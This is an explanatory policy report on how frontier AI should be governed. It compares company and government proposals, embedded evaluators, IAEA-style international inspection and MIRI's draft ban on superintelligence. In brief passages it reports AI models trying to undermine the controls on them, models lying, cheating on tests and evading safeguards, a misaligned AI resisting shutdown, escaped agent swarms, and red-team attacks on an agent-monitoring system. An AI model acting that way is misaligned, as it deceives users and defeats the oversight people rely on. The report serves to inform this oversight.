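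OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for federal law, proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent legal authority and more money and staff. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, already tests some models by agreement with their developers. Under the proposal, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

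OpenAI's plan covers more of a developer's internal activity than Hassabis's. An independent firm would audit each large developer every year, and assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine its internal use of powerful models, the security of its weights and its progress towards recursive self-improvement. This would give the government a lot of information but little power to stop a release, because the company would still make that decision, even though the plan argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. The deadline also makes the system's effectiveness depend on CAISI's budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI for specifying the limits on state law far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on.

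In June, Amodei called for an agency with the power to block unsafe models, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Three of the five elements in his November outline of a federal law concern outside scrutiny. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and auditing, and give embedded evaluators nearly the same access as employees.

Between those two statements, Anthropic pitched a weaker text to members of Congress, a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a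 model that escaped its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

The word "imminent" matters most because evaluators can rarely show that a particular disaster is about to happen, though they can often show that a model is more capable than the last and that its safeguards have holes. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The government already has other tools, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic's strongest models in June, when the company had to negotiate their release without an established procedure. A written standard would protect companies from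 improvised orders like that one, but the draft's standard was so high that it would also have kept officials from acting on the kind of evidence they are likely to get.

After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Amodei later said that he had not read it and that his staff had gone beyond their task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). His November principles are stronger, but they leave open the threshold for action, which was the most contested part of the draft.

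The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the least demanding of these arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The vice president presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and in December they agreed on a schedule (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to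 review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with weak ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded "assurance levels" that would make clear what a given audit can and cannot establish, and lists credible oversight of the auditors among the conditions for a working system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from strict rules about who may provide it, but the gap in oversight is real. The White House was considering giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

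| | Hassabis's standards body | OpenAI's blueprint | Amodei's principles and Anthropic's draft | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the test | The body, at first in consultation with developers | CAISI | A federal regime; the draft relied on registered evaluators | Each company sets its own internal standards |
| Who pays | Mostly industry | Taxpayers for CAISI, developers for yearly audits | Developers could pay the evaluators under the draft | Each company |
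| Who can delay a release | Nobody at first; later the body, by failing a model | CAISI, but only until its deadline | The government; under the draft, only for an imminent catastrophe | Only the company |
| What happens on refusal | Nothing at first; later, no access to the US market | Penalties for breaking the law, but no power to block | An agency like the one Amodei described in June could block the model | No legal consequence |
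| May states go further? | Hassabis does not discuss it | No, on frontier safety | Yes in most areas, for Amodei; the draft would have overridden some state laws | Yes |

### What is already law

American states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

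SB 53 does not require companies to have an outside audit or to get permission to release a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote before the law passed, recommended an approach of "trust but verify". SB 53 mostly makes companies' claims public and leaves much of the verifying to whistleblowers and officials who read the reports. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures as Anthropic's draft bill, 50 people or $1 billion. But California uses them to decide which dangers a company must plan for, while the draft used them to decide when the government could stop a model. A figure that makes sense for planning can be much too high for deciding when to stop a model.

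OpenAI sees a consensus in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and would base a federal law on the requirements they share. Several American developers have also accepted obligations abroad by signing the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

One of the sharpest disagreements is over whether states could still go further under a federal law. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt, or override, state laws on the same frontier risks, but to leave states free to act on matters such as child protection and data centres' effects on electricity. Companies would then face a single set of rules on frontier risks. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preemption for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

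METR estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues, task length will grow about a thousandfold in three years. The only law on the subject would then be a federal law with outdated thresholds, which states could not fix.

Anthropic's position on federal preemption of state AI laws has changed. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. The October draft would have overridden some state laws. In November, Mowshowitz quoted Amodei as writing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would allow preemption only for the specific things a federal law already covers.

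Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable under tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by someone else's carelessness. A company that obeyed every AI regulation could still have to pay if it had failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI likewise opposes blanket protection from liability. Lawsuits give companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed, but courts act after the harm has happened. The threat of damages also deters less when the possible harm exceeds the company's total assets, as it would in the worst accidents with superintelligence.

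Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal AI legislation has largely stalled. But Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and many of them want a bill. The White House may resist it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While Congress has been debating, two companies have given outside evaluators access. Amodei's essay of September 2026 proposed that every frontier developer give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the training process and the finished models.

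Anthropic put this into practice in October, when it announced that six METR staff had such access. In its update on independent evaluators, the company compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these projects. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control. They will ask whether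 training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters when access is partial, because readers can then tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September 12 promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Four months of work on a chosen subject is useful for research but is a poor way to catch problems that appear later or in another department.

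Outside researchers have proposed minimum terms for embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatures, asks that evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the companies they assess and no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to host several organisations and let them say where they disagree. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. It would start with the monitoring of internal AI agents, their permissions and the alignment of the models. By these terms, Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on access. Both companies have a right to redact, which is hard to reconcile with full editorial control, though some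 redaction is unavoidable when evaluators see security details and trade secrets.

### Bank examiners and Enron's auditor

The main objection is that evaluators without legal backing depend on the companies they judge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that banks have on-site supervisors but points out that the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks that without similar government enforcement, Anthropic's evaluators will resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

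Karpf argues that money and careers make it hard for outside evaluators to be independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who sit beside its staff and have the same skills will either earn similar salaries, from funders with a stake in the company, or earn far less and eventually apply for a job there. They will also be reluctant to offend a likely employer. Independence is harder still because AI safety is a small field where many people already know one another.

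Enron's audits failed even though American law required public companies to have their accounts audited. Enron chose and paid its auditor, Andersen, which also earned large consulting fees from the company, and nobody in government routinely inspected Andersen's work. After Enron collapsed, Congress kept compulsory audits but created a public board to inspect audit firms and barred the firms from selling many other services to the companies they audited. A law requiring every AI developer to hire an evaluator could therefore repeat the mistake if it let developers choose, pay and supervise their evaluators, as the White House Accord currently does. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for the regulator, and a bank cannot dismiss them.

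Supporters of voluntary access reply that it can come before law and make the law better. Nobody has much experience of inspecting a frontier developer from within, so a legislature that wrote detailed duties today might choose the wrong ones. Hassabis relies on the same sequence, with voluntary tests first and compulsory ones once they work. GovAI recommends that developers begin now and treats its proposals as a starting point. Early access has already exposed weaknesses that a regulator might have taken years to become competent enough to find. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

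This reply works only if the law follows. Voluntary access lets companies cite their cooperation when they argue that compulsion is unnecessary, and the difference between Altman's September pledge and the November agreements suggests that promises can weaken before anyone enforces them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the arrangement may amount to little if findings don't affect a company's decisions. Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute, since a published refutation would at least be hard to ignore.

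### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic offer a test of these arguments because they include findings the company had reason to dislike. In its November 5 review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR said the report had understated how much AI was speeding up research. A fully captured evaluator would have withheld this criticism, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish it a few weeks before a planned sale of shares to the public.

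Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that an outside opinion can influence a company, since Anthropic did not give METR's findings as its reason.

The episode also supports part of the case against relying on METR. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The published disagreement is evidence of METR's independence, but not that it has any authority Anthropic cannot revoke. Because of Anthropic's redactions, other researchers must also take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

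METR's review also came too late to stop anything. It appeared in November and covered the models of mid-July. By METR's own trend, the length of task that the best models could complete had roughly doubled in the nearly four months between. An evaluator with the power to hold back a model would need to judge it before the developer began using it, which would require access during training and many more staff.

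METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so METR's review did not call for withdrawing a product or stopping a training run. Anthropic has shown that it will tolerate public criticism of its measurements, but nobody yet knows what Anthropic or OpenAI would do if an evaluator on its premises concluded that its most valuable model was too dangerous to use. Under the agreements they have signed, the companies would still make that decision.

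## An international agency that inspects and sets standards

An American law could give evaluators the power to stop a dangerous model, but it would not cover models trained in other countries. A developer could move its training abroad, and a foreign competitor might never be subject to the law. Moving is already practical. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi.

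Harm from AI also crosses borders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that people anywhere can use a model online or download an open one, that thieves may copy a closed one, and that running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. So people in a country with careful rules are still exposed to models from a country with none. Fear of losing the race to build AI can also lead the careful country to weaken its rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that trying to reach AGI first could set off a race to the bottom on safety and its regulation.

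Companies' threats to leave deserve some scepticism. A frontier data centre takes a long time to build, uses as much electricity as a city and depends on chips whose export the US government controls. A developer that left would still want American customers, and under Hassabis's plan it would eventually have to pass the tests to sell to them. The case for an international agency rests more on rival projects that no single country's law covers. A limit in the United States or China does not slow projects in the other country, so each government has a reason to refuse a limit that binds it alone. Both might accept a shared limit if they trusted an inspector to check compliance. The usual model for such an inspector, in OpenAI's 2023 plan and many since, is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

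### How the atomic agency works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are keeping that promise. Most of them made the promise by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

The work begins with a declaration. A government tells the agency what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how each facility works, and it reports later changes. The agency then does a kind of bookkeeping. For each site and period, it compares the material that should be there with the material that is:

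missing material = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30. It should end the year with 90. If it measures 88, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal because no plant can measure its material perfectly. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount a country would need for a bomb, so it knows how large a gap to worry about.

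Inspectors visit the sites to check the records. They count and weigh containers, take samples, and examine the seals and cameras left on earlier visits. These checks once covered mainly the sites that a country had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared work. After inspectors uncovered it in 1991, the agency drew up an optional additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and look for traces of nuclear activity.

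If a country seems to have broken its agreement, the agency's director general reports this to a board of 35 governments. The board can find the country in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The agency has little power to punish countries itself. Trager and colleagues describe these referrals as slow and contentious, because the great powers' interests diverge.

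In North Korea the technical steps worked, but the political ones mostly failed. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion. Within a year the agency's inspectors had caught the false declaration, because their samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. North Korea refused to let them see two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium work for some years, but North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

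### Chips, models and secrets

An AI agency could follow the same steps, though each would bring a difficulty of its own.

| Step | What the atomic agency does | What an AI agency could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Records a country's nuclear material and sites | Record large stocks of chips, data centres and training runs | Improvements in algorithms do not show up in a list of equipment |
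| Accounting | Looks for missing material | Match chips, and the hours they run, to declared work | A stolen copy of a model leaves nothing missing |
| Inspection | Weighs, samples, seals and films | Visit data centres, read logs and test models | Inspectors would see valuable secrets |
| Finding | Its board judges whether a country broke its agreement | A board judges whether a project broke a limit | No agreed measure of danger |
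| Referral | Sends the case to the Security Council | Do the same, or trigger trade restrictions | The United States and China both have a veto in the Council |

AI most resembles nuclear technology in its hardware. Advanced AI chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The largest training runs need many thousands of chips, in buildings that satellites can photograph and power companies must supply. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, proposes a global registry of who buys, holds and uses high-performance chips, based on reports from cloud companies and chip makers.

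Inspectors would have to account for chips very precisely. A gap of a few per cent, which might be harmless at a small nuclear plant, could hide an entire frontier training run at a large computing site. If inspectors at a site with a million chips could match 95% of the computing to declared work, the equivalent of 50,000 chips would remain unexplained. If each chip did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training, those 50,000 could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

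A deeper problem is that a model can be copied without anything going missing, whereas stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a plant's stock short by that amount. The thief can also run the copy on far fewer chips than the developer needed for training. An agency could therefore police the creation of a dangerous model much better than its spread. It would have to inspect the security around the weights before training finished, since it could hardly recover every copy afterwards. Christoph recognises that AI is harder to contain than nuclear material and proposes tracking compute for that reason, but a compute registry would help much more with finding training runs than with finding copies.

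Developers and their governments would worry about what the inspectors learned. Trager and colleagues write that states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets. An inspector at an AI company might need to remember only a few sentences to pass on a training method worth billions of dollars. Anthropic, which redacted evidence even from METR's report, would presumably show less to a team that included Chinese officials.

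The inspectors would also have no equivalent of the 8 kilograms. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. One of Christoph's markers for the development of AGI is a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10²² operations. California's threshold is more than a thousand times higher. OpenAI used over three times Christoph's figure to train GPT-3 in 2020, so a treaty with that threshold would have counted GPT-3 as AGI development, although it could barely do arithmetic.

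Testing the models directly would help only up to a point. Christoph would require a system to keep to its ethical constraints in more than 99.99% of 10,000 test scenarios, which allows no failures. A system that misbehaved once in every 3,300 such situations would still have about a 5% chance of passing. Anthropic's agents took more than a billion actions in a single month, so a fault that rare could still appear often.

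An AI agency would also inspect different countries from the IAEA. The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency would have to start with the countries leading in AI, because the most dangerous models would appear there first. So the United States and China would have to accept closer inspection of their AI companies than they have ever allowed the IAEA at their weapons sites.

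### A United Nations body or a club of certified countries

Christoph would give most of the work to one organisation, created by treaty under the United Nations. It would enforce a worldwide moratorium on unauthorised AGI development, coordinate a shared research programme and oversee how its members used the results. An assembly of states, companies and civil society groups would set its direction. A smaller executive council that included the leading AI nations would run it, deciding by qualified majority so that no country had a veto. Separate boards would advise on science and ethics.

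The agency's inspectors would visit high-risk sites every quarter and other sites every year, and 30% of their visits would be unannounced. The independent auditors would rotate every two years to keep them from growing too close to the companies. A project that trained AGI without permission or evaded monitoring could lose access to compute and face fines or prosecution. It would have to comply fully for 24 months to get the restrictions lifted.

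This plan would put experts, inspectors and penalties in one place. It tries to remove the veto, but if a state refused to comply, the organisation would still have to turn to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each block action. The plan would also be slow to carry out. Christoph expects the organisation to take five to seven years to become fully operational. The IAEA opened about four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and full inspections of a country's declared material came only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By contrast, the simple extrapolation from Cotra's figures gives superintelligence within a year.

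Trager and colleagues would leave most inspection to national regulators. Their International AI Organization would check whether a country's rules met a common minimum and whether its officials enforced them. It would certify countries, not companies or individual projects. Countries in the scheme would refuse imports whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips.

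Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each government oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground a plane, but the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. In shipping, ports can similarly turn away or detain vessels from countries that fail to meet the standards. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

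Sanctions are usually weakened because each country wants others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues therefore propose making enforcement a condition of certification. If Brazil kept importing from an uncertified country because the goods were cheap, it would lose its own certificate, and other members would then have to restrict trade with Brazil. A member could avoid enforcing the rules without penalty only if the other members agreed not to enforce them either.

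National regulators would also keep foreign inspectors away from most company secrets. A poor country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. The scheme could begin with a few willing countries and grow, whereas a UN treaty has to satisfy many governments from the start.

The import rule would be hard to apply now. So many companies use AI to write software, design products and answer customers that almost any shipment might involve AI from an uncertified country. Customs officers cannot tell which model wrote a line of code. A ban on particular AI services would be easier to enforce but weaker. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, on the grounds that arms control takes longer. A government could therefore avoid the scheme by moving its most capable project into the defence ministry.

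Trade pressure works best on countries that depend on foreign markets more than those markets depend on them, which does not describe the United States. Aviation offers some hope that other countries can still sway it. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China grounded the model first, Europe followed, and the United States grounded it two days after China. But airlines had other planes to fly, and countries that depend on American AI models and chips would find it harder to refuse them. The Netherlands and Taiwan could cut off supplies to the American chip industry, but they depend on the United States for their security.

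Certification looks easier to start, but the UN body looks better suited to dealing with a project that threatens everybody. Neither can do much without the United States and China.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No worldwide body yet has the right to send inspectors into an AI company. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to review the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others can compare their policies. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can give orders.

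AI was a main subject when world leaders met at the UN in September 2026, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. The scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face incident. On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, in effect requesting more international rules than the US government would accept.

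Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which scheduled the next exchange for November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to refer to all AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats.

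If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Washington could use a hotline to explain what had happened before Beijing mistook it for an act of war. But each government would learn only what the other chose to report. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), though some experts still valued the working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

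Britain wants to go further through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered in September to act as an impartial mediator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On November 30 he warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*). The independent checks would be closer to inspection than anything else these governments have proposed, though their value would depend largely on who chose the checkers.

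Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Yet the government will seek the international deal before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). This order makes some sense, because a British law would reach few of the leading developers, but it could leave Britain with neither a deal nor a law at the end of 2027.

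One advantage of the G20 is that the United States and China both belong to it. Christoph credits the group with coordinating a quick response to the 2008 financial crisis but notes that it cannot enforce its members' commitments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the British plan needs both powers. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. The "coalition of the willing" in its headline would be easier to form, but without the United States and China it would contain very few of the developers that it most needed to inspect.

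In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China has emphasised helping developing countries to build and use AI, which will appeal to governments that expect to have little say in an American-led scheme. The proposal could also leave the world with two sets of standards, one backed by China and the other by the United States, the countries that most need to agree.

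### The countries left outside

Governments without frontier developers have a good reason to be wary of an agency modelled on the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, and its other members must forgo nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty promises them help with peaceful nuclear technology and commits the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. India considered the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign it and built its own bomb.

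An AI agency could create the same two classes if it approved the existing leaders and turned newcomers away on safety grounds. The excluded countries might lose more than the non-nuclear states did, because countries that kept superintelligence for themselves could control the source of most new medicines, machines and defences, rather than one kind of weapon. The leaders might promise to share the results, but nobody could force them to keep the promise once they were far ahead. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but Russia later invaded it.

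Supporters of an agency reply that its members can share both power and benefits. Trager and colleagues want countries without frontier AI to have seats on the governing board, and they want an international programme to spread safe AI technology. Their standards would also apply to every country, so a newcomer could earn a certificate by meeting them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers no such route, because it recognises only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states.

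Under Christoph's more detailed voting scheme, each country with advanced AI would start with 100 votes in the assembly, each middle-tier country with 50 and every other country with 25. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes. If 5 countries were in the top tier, 45 in the middle and 140 in the lowest, the top tier would hold less than 8% of the 6,450 votes. But top-tier countries would also get extra votes for their technological contributions, and middle-tier countries for their population. Christoph does not say how many extra votes there would be, and that number could decide who controls the assembly.

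No country or coalition could hold more than 40% of the votes. This cap would stop a bloc from passing measures alone, but critical decisions would need a two-thirds majority, so a bloc with 35% could veto them. The leading AI countries might insist on that veto power before joining. The IAEA makes a similar concession by reserving ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

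The benefits in Christoph's plan include technology transfer, money and retraining for workers who lose their jobs, with an early trial of AI teaching tools in rural schools in South Asia. One precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and gave developing countries financial help to replace them. Rich countries lost little by sharing substitutes for refrigerator gases, but they would be much less willing to share a technology that could decide a war.

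If a country receives its share by using a model on servers in Virginia or Beijing, the host can cut it off during a quarrel. A data centre on its own soil would give it more independence, but would also give the agency another site to inspect.

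## A treaty that forbids superintelligence until it is safe

Standards bodies and inspectors can enforce a safety rule only if somebody knows what a safe superintelligence would look like, and supporters of a ban think nobody does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that regulators know no better than developers how to align very advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction from AI. They want states to forbid superintelligence until researchers know how to align it, which they think could take decades.

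Under a staged plan, developers treat one model's good behaviour as a reason to build a slightly more capable one. Scher and colleagues reject that inference because they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems that people could no longer correct. They think a long run of successful stages would be weak evidence about the final stage.

### Four premises and the doubts about them

The case for prohibition rests on four premises:

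1. Developers can reach superintelligence with methods like today's.
2. A superintelligence built that way would not, by default, pursue the aims its makers intended.
3. Humanity could not recover from the failure.
4. Only an agreement among states can stop everyone from building it.

AI has improved quickly enough to make the claim about current methods plausible. Scher and colleagues note that in five years AI went from failing to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. METR has since found that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. But training works best where a computer can grade the answer, and Anthropic still finds large gaps in Claude's ability to choose research goals. If superintelligence needs an idea that nobody has had yet, a ban would be less urgent. This ban could also become useless, because the new method might need far fewer chips,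 and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not withstand such a method.

They expect misalignment because nobody can set a model's goals by hand or read them from its weights. Developers have also failed at easier tasks, such as stopping models from lying to users, cheating on tests, or ignoring their safeguards when people trick them. Amodei is more hopeful because researchers can now study such faults in models that cannot yet do catastrophic harm. AI could also do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that an AI able to solve the problem might already be dangerous, while a weaker one might not solve it. OpenAI's automated "research intern" makes the plan more practical than it was in 2025, but people would still have to judge whether the AI's solution would work on a system far more capable than any they had tested.

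One can argue for a ban without being certain that superintelligence would be misaligned. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of responding AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

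A rough calculation shows how long a halt would have to last before the deaths superintelligence could have prevented outweighed that risk. A 10% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a halt would have to last about 130 years to result in as many deaths. If it could prevent them all, 13 years would be enough. The calculation assumes that the halt removes the whole risk, and the 10% is a judgement, not a measured frequency. It also leaves out the future generations who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Still, people who expect superintelligence to cure almost everything have a reason to resist a halt of several decades, even if they accept the 10% estimate.

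Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive wars, engineered diseases and mass unemployment, but may be unable to reverse a loss of control over AI, because an AI with the wrong aims would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or building a rival. A sceptic can reply that there would probably be some warning before a disaster. Weaker models would fail first, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident, and people could use the time to strengthen their defences. Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders would keep up. Even if people can eventually secure all important software, AI may be able to attack it before they have finished. Some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to stop. Corrections that work on models people can switch off may also fail on a model that can prevent this.

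Scher and colleagues think no country can solve the problem alone. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce a ban elsewhere, another country's developers might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates show that a lasting halt needs an agreement, but not that governments could reach one or would keep it.

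### What the draft agreement would forbid

MIRI's fifteen-article draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the draft limits how much computing a project can use. It treats any unauthorised project that exceeds the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owner intends.

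| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
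| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in one cluster | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

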